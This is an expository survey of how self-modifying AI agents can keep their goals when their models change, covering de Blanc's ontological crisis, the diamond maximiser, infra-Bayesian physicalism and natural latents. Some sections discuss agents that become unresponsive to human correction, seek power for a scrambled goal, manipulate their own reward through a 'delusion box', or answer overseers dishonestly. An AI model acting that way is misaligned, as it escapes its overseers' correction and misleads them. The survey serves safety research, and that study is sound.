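The theorem assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution, which excludes external change. Suppose the robot could already see colours in its camera images but ignored them, and another agent then installs the gate. Examples from before the installation give no reason to distinguish colours, so if the robot applies the validation gate to them, it will reject the refinement it now needs. It has to collect new examples first, and the theorem does not determine when the old ones are no longer relevant.

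Adding a sensor causes a different problem because it changes the inputs. The robot's old examples contain no colour readings, just as the coffee robot's records contained nothing about rain. The theorem covers an agent that uses its existing inputs in new ways, but it doesn't provide a way to combine examples with different inputs.

The analysis also considers one kind of edit at a time. Suppose an agent has two yes-or-no features and can use only one of them in any rule. If it acquires eight more features, it has 20 possible rules, such as "yes if feature 3 is present", and the VC dimension is at most 4. If it instead keeps two features but learns to combine them freely, the VC dimension is 4. If it makes both edits, the VC dimension is 1,024. The paper recommends a cap on the learner as a whole, since separate caps on its parts can't prevent such increases.

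Finally, a hypothesis class specifies which predictions an agent can make, but not what its concepts mean. Suppose all blue crates are heavy and all red ones are light. A robot that replaces colour with weight in its model has the same VC dimension as before and makes the same predictions about these crates. But if its goal was to collect red crates, that goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

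### Learnability as a condition for safety

Wang, Dorchen and Jin also use the theorem in an argument about AI safety, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They point out that tests of an agent's behaviour apply only to the agent as it is now. They argue that an agent that can modify itself must also remain "teachable", meaning that after any series of permitted modifications, it can still take in corrections from people and apply them beyond the cases that prompted them.

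They compare the agent's capacity with the number of corrections it receives, which is usually small. A polynomial of degree 999 can pass through 20 corrected points while its predictions elsewhere hardly change. Similarly, an agent with too much capacity could treat each correction as a special case. It would then behave well when tested on the same cases again, without having learned anything general.

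Wang and colleagues also worry about agents that shrink their set of hypotheses. An agent might drop a concept such as deception or consent because it doesn't help to earn reward, and it would then treat later corrections involving that concept as noise. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because removing hypotheses can't increase the VC dimension. They therefore propose a further condition, a "learnability floor", which requires the agent to reject any edit that leaves it too unresponsive to correction. One way to measure responsiveness is to give the agent a fixed batch of corrections and see how much its behaviour changes. They leave the floor's level to be set for each application and want something outside the agent's control to enforce it.

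They illustrate the idea with a small simulation. Two learners train on the same artificial classification task, but one stops when the sum of its training step sizes reaches a limit, while the other continues. Both then receive the same corrections:

| | Capped | Uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step sizes | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy on similar data | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 | 0.370 |
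| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gained from corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The two learners are about equally accurate, but the uncapped one has almost twice as large a gap between test and training loss and gains 12% less from the corrections. Both differences are smaller than the spread of the results, so the evidence is weak. Each learner's hypothesis class also stays fixed, so the simulation doesn't test how enlarging the class affects correction.

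## Translating a goal into a new ontology

The robot that wants red crates but now models only their weight faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model uses only classical physics, so its goal depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

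An agent with a fixed ontology would avoid such crises, but de Blanc points out that it wouldn't be very powerful. He proposes that programmers define the goal in an ontology they understand and use a systematic procedure to translate it into others. If the agent considers many possible ontologies, the procedure can translate the goal into all of them before the agent starts running.

### A map from new states to old ones

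De Blanc's models have finitely many states, like the model of the robot with the crate, and the agent doesn't observe the states directly. For each action x, a table Tˣ has one column per current state, listing the probability of each next state. A table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

To translate the goal, de Blanc uses a table φ that assigns every new state s′ a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of s′ is then the expected utility of the old states it maps to:

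U₁(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) U₀(s)

He sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

To find such a map, he adds a second table, φ⁻¹, which translates old states into new ones. It needn't be a true inverse. He then chooses both tables so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible, which is an approximate form of bisimulation. He measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero if the distributions p and q are equal and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For tables, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The quantity to minimise is

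Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The products are read from right to left. φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ translates a new state into the old model, performs action x there, and translates the result back. A₀φ translates a new state into the old model and gives what the sensors should report. The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra φ⁻¹ before A₀ and an extra φ before A₁, which makes the tables' dimensions incompatible, but the paper's text describes the version given here.

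### A corridor with one more cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for φ and φ⁻¹ by hill climbing, which starts from random tables and makes small improvements until none is left. The search got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

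| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility is 1 for old cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the new utilities are the last row of the table: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should still go to the right end.

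The sensor readings determine how φ maps the end cells. If φ assigned new cell 5 to old cell 3, the old model would predict that the agent sees neither end, but the agent sees the right end, so the divergence would be infinite. The middle cells all look the same to the agent, so φ can split new cell 3 between two old cells.

The table in the other direction is less tidy:

| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
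|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent steps right from new cell 2, which takes it to new cell 3. In the translation, new cell 2 becomes old cell 2, a step right leads to old cell 3, and old cell 3 translates back to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and new cell 3 with probability 0.283. φ⁻¹ has to spread its probabilities because sending old cell 3 to new cell 4 with certainty would rule out new cell 3, the correct result.

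Translating from one model to the other and back shows how much information is lost. Starting from the old model, the cells at either end always return to themselves, and cells 2 and 3 do so with probabilities 0.851 and 0.856. (De Blanc's paper gives a probability of 0.137 that old cell 3 returns as old cell 1, but his tables give 0.001.) In the opposite direction, new cell 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, because the old model's four states can't distinguish all five new cells. De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect, which overstates the accuracy of the second.

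### What the map can't take into account

De Blanc treats the sensor readings and actions as fixed properties of the agent's body, and he leaves the problem of replacing sensors or motors to others. If the agent gained a sensor for the distance to the right wall, A₁ would have rows that A₀ lacks, so the formula couldn't compare the two. If it learned to jump two cells, there would be a new table for jumping but no old table to compare it with. The method therefore covers changes in the hidden states, but not an agent that modifies its own sensors or actions.

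The formula also does not depend on why the agent needs a new model, so it gives the same φ whether the corridor always had five cells or someone has just lengthened it. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that a change in a model's level of detail and a change in the circumstances in which an agent pursues its goal need different treatment. For example, suppose the owner wants the agent at the right end because there is a safe in the last cell. If the corridor was always five cells long, the safe is in cell 5 and the translated goal is correct. If builders have added a cell on the right, the safe is in cell 4 and the agent guards an empty cell. If they added the cell on the left, the safe is in cell 5 and the translated goal is again correct.

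An owner who wanted a lookout at the far wall would send the agent to cell 5 in all three cases. The right translation thus depends on the building work and the purpose of the goal, neither of which appears in the tables. De Blanc expects the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. After the building work, they no longer describe the same reality, since the old model correctly described a corridor that is now gone.

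The requirement that labels don't matter creates another difficulty. Suppose the robot in the warehouse can't see colour and there is no gate, but its model still distinguishes red crates from blue ones, and its goal is to hold a red one. Its new model distinguishes heavy crates from light ones, which also behave alike. Red can be matched perfectly with either heavy or light, so the formula can't distinguish the two maps, although one of them may reverse the goal. Matching by structure preserves a goal only if the things the agent values behave differently from the things it doesn't.

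A translated utility is an average of old ones, so it can't be higher than the best old utility or lower than the worst. The person with the carton gave coffee with fresh milk a utility of 10 and coffee with sour milk −10. If φ maps oat drink to fresh milk with probability 0.7 and to sour milk with probability 0.3, coffee with oat drink gets a utility of 4. No choice of probabilities can raise this to 15, even if she would like coffee with oat drink better than anything she has tried.

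### A staircase of utilities

Suppose an agent on a line knows of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each at its number. It then finds that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious map assigns new positions 0 to 9 to old position 0, new positions 10 to 19 to old position 1, and so on. The translated utility is a step function, so the agent gains nothing by moving from 30 to 39 but gains a whole unit by moving from 39 to 40, although it presumably wanted to get as far along the line as it could.

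De Blanc's φ is stochastic, so it can smooth the steps in utility. If the four cells of his corridor had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, new cell 3 would get 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2, or about 1.5, and the five new cells would have utilities 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. But the formula has no term for smoothness. If the agent on the line has a sensor that reports which of the ten old positions it is in, A₀φ fits the readings exactly only if φ assigns every new position to a single old one, so the sensor terms favour the staircase.

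One remedy is to give the agent a prior over utility functions, which specifies how plausible each one is as a goal. The agent picks the most plausible function that agrees with the old one on average. On the line, the average utility of positions 30 to 39 must be 3, that of positions 40 to 49 must be 4, and so on. The staircase and the linear function (y − 4.5)/10, where y is the position, both meet this condition. A prior that favours smooth functions would select something like the linear function. The prior could also favour functions that short programs can compute, or functions that respect the symmetries of the new model.

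The designer has to supply this prior, which involves further value judgements. Suppose an agent is risk-averse about one resource, so that it prefers a guaranteed gain to an even chance of twice as much. If it discovers another resource, its old goal doesn't determine how risk-averse to be about that one. Assuming smoothness can also be wrong. If the agent on the line is rewarded for passing a door between positions 39 and 40, its utility should jump there.

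The map is often easier to find than de Blanc's method suggests, because the evidence for a new ontology may come with a translation from the old one. For example, special relativity replaced the old rule for adding velocities with one that gives almost the same results at low speeds. A robot that splits "dock" into "dock, red" and "dock, blue" knows which old state the new ones came from, but it still has to decide whether to assign them the same utility.

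### How a translation can fail

An agent might want to maximise pleasure over time and then learn about relativity, according to which moving clocks run slow. If it measures how long pleasure lasts by a clock on Earth, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, because their happy moments would then last longer by that clock. If it counts how much pleasure people experience before a fixed date on Earth, it might forbid them to move. Both goals agree with the old one at everyday speeds.

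For a highly capable AI system, one can roughly rank the ways in which a translation might fail by how dangerous they are:

| Result of the translation | Danger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't make sense of the world | None | It can't act effectively, but this is very unlikely, since its own observations led it to the new model |
| The goal is scrambled and the agent can't influence it | Low | The agent has no reason to prefer any action |
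| The goal is scrambled and the agent can influence it | Very high | It may seek power for a bizarre purpose, though people may notice |
| The old goal survives with large distortions | Highest | The agent's behaviour looks familiar, so people may not notice |
| The old goal survives with small distortions | High | Some safeguards may still work |

The "low" rating is doubtful. A scrambled goal might depend on the exact positions of the molecules in a gas, which the agent can't control in any useful way. But an agent that saw even a tiny chance of gaining such control could collect resources to find out whether it was possible. And if its goal favoured no action over any other, it would have no reason to shut down. Some lower-level part of the system, such as the program that manages its memory, might keep pursuing a narrower objective and end up directing the agent's behaviour.

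### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, the online encyclopedia started by AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, poses a test for any method of preserving goals: describe a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmers can define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but they may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of or how the agent's model represents them.

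Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, and write a utility function that measures diamond by counting the right bonds. The agent then sees results from nuclear physics experiments. Its hypotheses don't include nuclear physics, so the simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation. Arbital notes that an agent that cared only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon would behave the same way.

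If De Blanc's agent adopted the nuclear model and translated its goal, it would have to classify carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Because the bonds match, φ would probably map carbon-14 mostly to carbon. The match isn't perfect, because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen, which carbon atoms never did in the old model. The method classifies carbon-14 by how well the two models predict each other, but the classification should depend on what the agent should value. Arbital compares the problem to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person once one knows which parts of a mind chimpanzees have and which they lack. Later work uses the term "model splintering" for cases like these, in which features that used to occur together no longer do.

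The method also can't handle a model of realistic size, as de Blanc himself says, because φ has a column for every new state. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ states. A goal that adds up separate features of the world needs a much smaller table. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an ontology as a list of features, and the value of a course of events as the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. They want to infer a person's values from feedback, using a model whose features may differ from the person's. The model can be used in place of the person's ontology if a linear map turns its features into the person's and is consistent with what the person believes about each observation.

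The same idea works for carbon. If the old feature is the number of carbon atoms and the new features count carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 atoms separately, the old feature is the sum of the new ones. A weight of 1 per carbon atom becomes a weight of 1 per atom of each isotope. This is easy to compute, but it assumes that all three isotopes were "carbon" in the sense that mattered.

### Goals about percepts

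An agent doesn't have to translate a goal that refers only to its percepts, such as AIXI's goal of maximising reward. De Blanc notes that the agent's possible sequences of percepts stay the same while the rest of its ontology changes. He rejects such goals because people care about what an agent does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. A diamond maximiser whose goal was to see diamonds could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures of them.

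Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises an argument by Ring and Orseau that makes the objection more precise. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box, where the maximum is 1. If it tries to use the box, it expects an average reward of at least p. If it doesn't, it expects at most pr + (1 − p), because it gets r if the box exists and can't get more than 1 otherwise. It therefore prefers the box if

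p > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.6, this means a probability above 0.71. An agent that explores and finds the box will become almost certain that it exists and then use it. Ring and Orseau make similar arguments, without a complete proof, for agents that want to reach a goal defined by observations and for agents that want to predict their next observation.

Percepts also stop being a stable basis for a goal when the agent changes its sensors, as the robot does when it swaps its position sensor for a colour sensor.

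### Goals that search the new model

Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of that model. Let q be the most probable model given the agent's history h, and let z be a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility of h is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

where the sum runs over all z. Hibbard explains the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He wants them to be well, so he would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they really are. Similarly, an agent that cares about the diamonds in its model gains nothing from pictures that it knows to be fake. Hibbard supports this with two worked examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

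The programmers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's states directly. Instead they write a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and the agent searches its model for something that fits. After a change of ontology, the agent can repeat the search, so it doesn't need φ. But the search may find nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

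Arbital sketches two ways such a search for diamond might work. The agent could look for objects that each contain six small parts of one kind, six of a second kind and six of a third, all near one another, with each object bound to four others like it in a tetrahedron. This describes carbon atoms with six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, so it excludes carbon-14. The agent could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Both searches need models in which the agent can find objects and causes. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and there is no general way to find the diamonds in a program that predicts a webcam's output. Even if the agent learned a more readable model, that model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond". *Math for AI safety* asks more generally whether models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into one another,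 and calls natural latents "a first answer".

If the search finds several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. But "programmer" is also a concept in its old ontology, so it might have to find the programmers among quantum fields before it could ask them. A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that this is a serious problem. Whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics, and the meaning of the word would probably adjust along with the agent's other beliefs. The commenter thinks the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because people are tempted to write the definition of such a simple goal directly into the agent's model of the world. This is a good objection to fixed definitions, but it helps less with carbon-14, because the process that taught the agent about carbon may never have included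 a relevant case.

The programmers could also let the agent find the diamonds and ask it where they are. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) shows that training the agent on feedback about its behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest answer. Suppose the programmers can check claims about diamonds on the surface but not about buried ones. One agent learns to report what it believes, and another learns to give answers the programmers would judge true. Even if the programmers never make a mistake, both agents get perfect marks in training, but they may then give different answers about buried diamonds. A method that looks only at behaviour therefore can't be certain to select the honest agent. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

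### Goals about computations

A goal can refer to computations, as well as percepts, regardless of physics. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define goals over which computations the universe runs. They reject the idea that every theory of physics should come with a map from its states to the ontology in which the agent's values are defined. Their agent favours simple theories, and once a theory includes a rule for finding paperclips, adding that some constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red makes the theory only slightly more complex. The agent would then take such absurd theories much too seriously.

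Their alternative starts from a fixed list of programs. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program on the list. Only one such assignment is correct, but the agent doesn't know which, because it can't run every program. Each theory of physics has its own set of physical states and specifies how these relate to the programs' outputs. A procedure called the bridge transform then produces α, the set of all computational universes compatible with what physically happens. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the physical universe runs that program.

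For example, suppose the agent has no idea whether a program will output 0 or 1. A lamp is on with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.9 if it is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe doesn't run the program is at most one minus the difference between these two distributions, which here is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the output made no difference to the lamp or to anything else, the bound would be 1, so the program might not be running.

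The agent tries to minimise a loss that depends on the correct computational universe and on α. Every theory of physics leads to an α of the same type, so the goal doesn't need translating when the theory changes. The loss also doesn't depend on the agent's sets of actions and observations, so a new sensor needn't change it. Selfish agents, which care only about their own experiences, are an exception. Their loss function has to refer to their own source code, so an agent that rewrote its code would have to decide whether the new program still counted as itself.

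To apply this to diamonds, one first chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A history counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it under that theory. Kosoy and Appel work out a similar case for an agent that wants gliders, which are moving patterns in the Game of Life. They leave open what to do if the chosen theory involves chance.

The choice of theory settles the question of carbon-14 by definition. One could define diamond by its everyday properties or by its molecular structure, and Kosoy and Appel say neither is the single right choice. A more troubling consequence is that the goal doesn't depend on what runs the computation, so a computer that simulated a universe full of diamonds in enough detail would serve it as well as real diamonds would. That may be acceptable for goals about minds, if one thinks a simulated person is a person,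 but it isn't what most people mean by making diamonds.

### More computations can't be worse

The original theory also restricts what an agent can want. Under its monotonicity principle, the universe running more computations can never increase the loss. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome and having both must be the best. The agent can't prefer no experience at all to being in the green room, however unpleasant that room is.

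The restriction arises because the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. A closer look at the world might always reveal more computations. An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. In AXRP's episode 14 (2022), Kosoy presents this as a way to handle environments that the agent can't fully describe. If such an agent thought a computation was bad, it would have to assume in the worst case that the universe was already running that computation, so the agent could never do anything to prevent it.

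The monotonicity principle is not a problem for a diamond maximiser, which has no reason to think that any computation is bad, but it is a serious problem for human values. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* objects that the principle contradicts the intuition that creating people who suffer is actively bad, and argues that with some reasonable extra assumptions the problem affects infra-Bayesianism in general. Kosoy and Appel call the principle's consequences odd and suggest, among other possibilities, that humans aren't perfect physicalists or that something is wrong with the theory.

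*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a new bridge transform, also due to Kosoy. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the theory allows. An agent can then believe that a program isn't running, and can prefer that it doesn't run. However, more precise beliefs can now add possibilities, which couldn't happen under the old transform.

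For example, take a program with two possible outputs and a world with only one physical state. An agent that has no idea what the output is concludes that the universe isn't running the program, because nothing physical depends on the output. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes instead that the universe is running the program. Kosoy and Appel had expected a simpler change of this kind to make it harder for the agent to learn. Nobody has yet shown how well a physicalist agent can learn with either transform, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the biggest gap in the theory.

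## When a concept in one model can be recovered from another

A goal about diamonds or red crates refers to latent (unobserved) variables in the agent's model, and a new model may not contain them. De Blanc's method searches for a map between the two models but can't guarantee that a good one exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a good map must exist.

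Wentworth and Lorell consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to the same observations but may explain them with different latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the idea that two models can agree on every prediction and have nothing in common internally. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

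Suppose both agents watch the robot at the gate that admits only red crates. The robot tries each crate twice, bringing it back out if it gets in. Half the crates get through both times, and the other half fail both times. Alice explains this by the crate's colour. Every blue crate weighs more than 20 kilograms and every red one less, so Bob, who has no concept of colour, explains it by weight in grams. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, since any weight above 20 kilograms means "blue", but Bob's isn't a function of hers, because colour doesn't determine a crate's weight in grams.

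### Mediation and redundancy

Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the results of the two attempts. The theorem uses two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent, given the value of the latent.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

Colour meets both conditions. Once Alice knows the colour, the first attempt gives her no more information about the second, and she can learn the colour from either attempt. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a natural latent. Weight also mediates between the attempts, but it isn't a natural latent, because no attempt reveals how many grams a crate weighs.

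The theorem is that a latent that mediates determines every latent that is redundant. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant latent. In the exact case, the proof takes four steps:

1. Each part determines Λ′, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix a value λ of the mediator. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. Let p be the probability, given λ, that Λ′ takes some value v. Then f₁(X₁) equals v with probability p, and so does f₂(X₂). Since they are always equal, the probability that both equal v is also p. Since they are independent, it is p × p.
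4. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. This holds for every v, and the probabilities add up to one, so a single value has probability 1.

Knowing λ is therefore enough to know Λ′. In the example, weight mediates and colour is redundant, so weight must determine colour. This remains true whatever Alice and Bob observe later, because conditioning can't change a relation that holds with probability 1.

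A natural latent is thus a function of every mediator, and every redundant latent is a function of the natural latent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so the two latents differ only in the names of their values.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

The approximate theorem measures errors in bits. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once one knows X. It is 0 if X determines Y, and 1 if Y is still like the toss of a fair coin. The mediation error ε\_med is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share, given Λ. The redundancy error ε\_red is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that either part leaves. The theorem then becomes

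H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε\_med + 2ε\_red

To see where the terms come from, suppose we know Λ and then learn X₁. At most ε\_red of the uncertainty about Λ′ remains. Learning X₁ removes at most the information it gives about X₂, which is no more than ε\_med, plus the uncertainty about Λ′ that would remain after learning X₂, which is no more than ε\_red.

If a latent has low entropy, one can guess it with high probability, because by a standard inequality the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the entropy in bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) cautions that low entropy may not be enough, but the inequality shows that it is.

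### A thousand tosses of one coin

Alice tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treats the first 500 tosses as X₁ and the rest as X₂. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂. She can estimate the bias from either half with a standard error of at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.02, so the two estimates nearly agree and the bias is approximately a natural latent. Individual tosses would be a poor choice of parts because one toss gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks for this reason.

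No number of tosses reveals every decimal place of the bias, however, so Alice has to round it. The rounding affects both errors. These are approximate values in bits:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0 | unlimited |
| The bias, sorted into ten equal bands | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Whether heads is more likely than tails | 2.46 | 0.06 |
| A constant | 3.38 | 0 |
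| The total number of heads in 1,000 tosses | 4.59 | 5.59 |

The two halves share 3.38 bits of information, and a constant latent explains none of it. With ten bands, Alice's latent has 3.32 bits of entropy. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, at most 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 bits of that entropy remain once his latent is known. This constrains Bob's model, but only loosely. With more tosses, Alice could use narrower bands and still have smaller errors.

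Using the total number of heads in place of the bias makes the halves more dependent than they were before, because anyone who knows the total and the number of heads in the first half can calculate the number in the second. In the discussion of an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, one of its authors makes the same point about dice, noting that someone who knew the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one could work out the last roll.

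A latent can also fail only the redundancy condition. Suppose Alice's latent consists of the bias and the first toss. It still mediates, but the second half leaves an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about that toss. If Bob's latent is just the bias, Alice can't recover the first toss from it.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a similar case with two batches of 1,000 tosses. Their redundant latent is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether most of its tosses were heads. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the formula, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits, or 0.058 if one counts the two redundancy errors separately. The actual value is about 0.04 bits.

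### Why no weaker condition is enough

Conversely, natural latents are the only mediators with this guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and is a function of every mediator Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which counts as a mediator because once X₁ is known, it provides no further information about X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition. The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary because a constant is a function of any variable.

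The converse doesn't rule out translation between a particular pair of models. If Alice's latent includes the first toss and Bob's happens to include it too, she can recover hers from his, though she had no guarantee in advance that she could.

Knowing more about how Bob learns can also give a guarantee where the theorem gives none. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that one method of training neural networks recovers a world's latents up to a linear map, for a broad class of worlds whose latents change by steady rules with added noise. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that two deep linear networks of a certain type, with different sizes and different training data, end up with the same representations up to a rotation when trained by stochastic gradient descent. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property, so the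 agreement comes from the training method.

### Which data have a natural latent

Many sets of observations have no natural latent. In the exact case, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must always be equal. If every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, both functions must be the same constant, and a constant mediates only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. A nonconstant exact natural latent therefore requires some combinations to be impossible, such as a crate that fails once and gets through once.

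A small amount of noise makes all combinations possible but only slightly reduces how well the concept can be recovered. If the gate jams on one in a hundred attempts with a red crate, colour still mediates, and a single attempt leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents wherever a system scrambles most of its state but conserves some of it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is one example, because it can be estimated nearly as well from any sizeable chunk of the gas, with nearly the same result, and distant chunks are almost independent once the temperature is known.

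The result depends on how one divides the data. One reader of the earlier post describes taking a donut from each of three boxes every day. All three boxes have the same share of big donuts, but boxes 1 and 2 have one share of vanilla donuts and box 3 has another. If these shares are unknown, a latent that explains why boxes 1 and 2 resemble each other has to include their share of vanilla. One can't learn that share from box 3's donuts, so there is no natural latent for all three boxes, although the donut sizes in all three clearly have something in common.

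Another reader suggests splitting each donut into its size and its flavour, so that the sizes have their own natural latent, but notes that with enough freedom to split things, one could find a "shared concept" behind tyres, trees and hydrogen atoms. A further reply is that an agent's sensors occupy particular places and times, which already suggests dividing observations by location. That seems reasonable for a camera but less so for an agent that learns from text. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division.

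*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of concept formation, which handles the donut example more directly. Each group of observations can have its own latent, so the share of big donuts can belong to all three boxes and the share of vanilla donuts to boxes 1 and 2. If two such models are both as efficient as the theory allows, any latent can be translated between them when taken together with the latents of all larger groups that contain its group. Natural latents are the special case with a single latent for the whole set of observations.

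### Latents that the data don't determine

The earlier post *Natural Latents* used a weaker form of redundancy, which required only that X₂ add almost no information about the latent once X₁ is known, and vice versa. The exact bias of the coin satisfies this condition fairly well, because after 500 tosses another 500 add only about half a bit. But so does a latent that combines the bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day, since neither half of the tosses provides any information about the rain.

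Bob's model may not contain the rainfall, so Alice can't expect to recover it from his model. A March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper therefore gave a weaker guarantee, that once Bob's latent is known, Alice's adds no information about the observations. They call latents of this weaker kind "stochastic", and call a latent "deterministic" if each part of the observations determines it.

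Coarsening a stochastic natural latent sometimes makes it deterministic. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples below the same temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but each reveals whether it is below the threshold, and that coarser fact is a deterministic natural latent.

Proving that this is always possible has turned out to be hard. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report that after about 20 hours working through the proof, they found a step that fails, with an error that can be arbitrarily large. They still believed the result. They ran numerical searches, only over observations with two or three possible values, and compared the best latent of each kind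 by the sum of its mediation error and both redundancy errors. The deterministic sum was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one.

A new proof in August 2026 showed that the deterministic total is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one for any two observations with finitely many values. A language model helped write the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Others soon lowered the factor from 1,771 to 96, showed that it can't be below 1.948, and proved a version for any number of observations.

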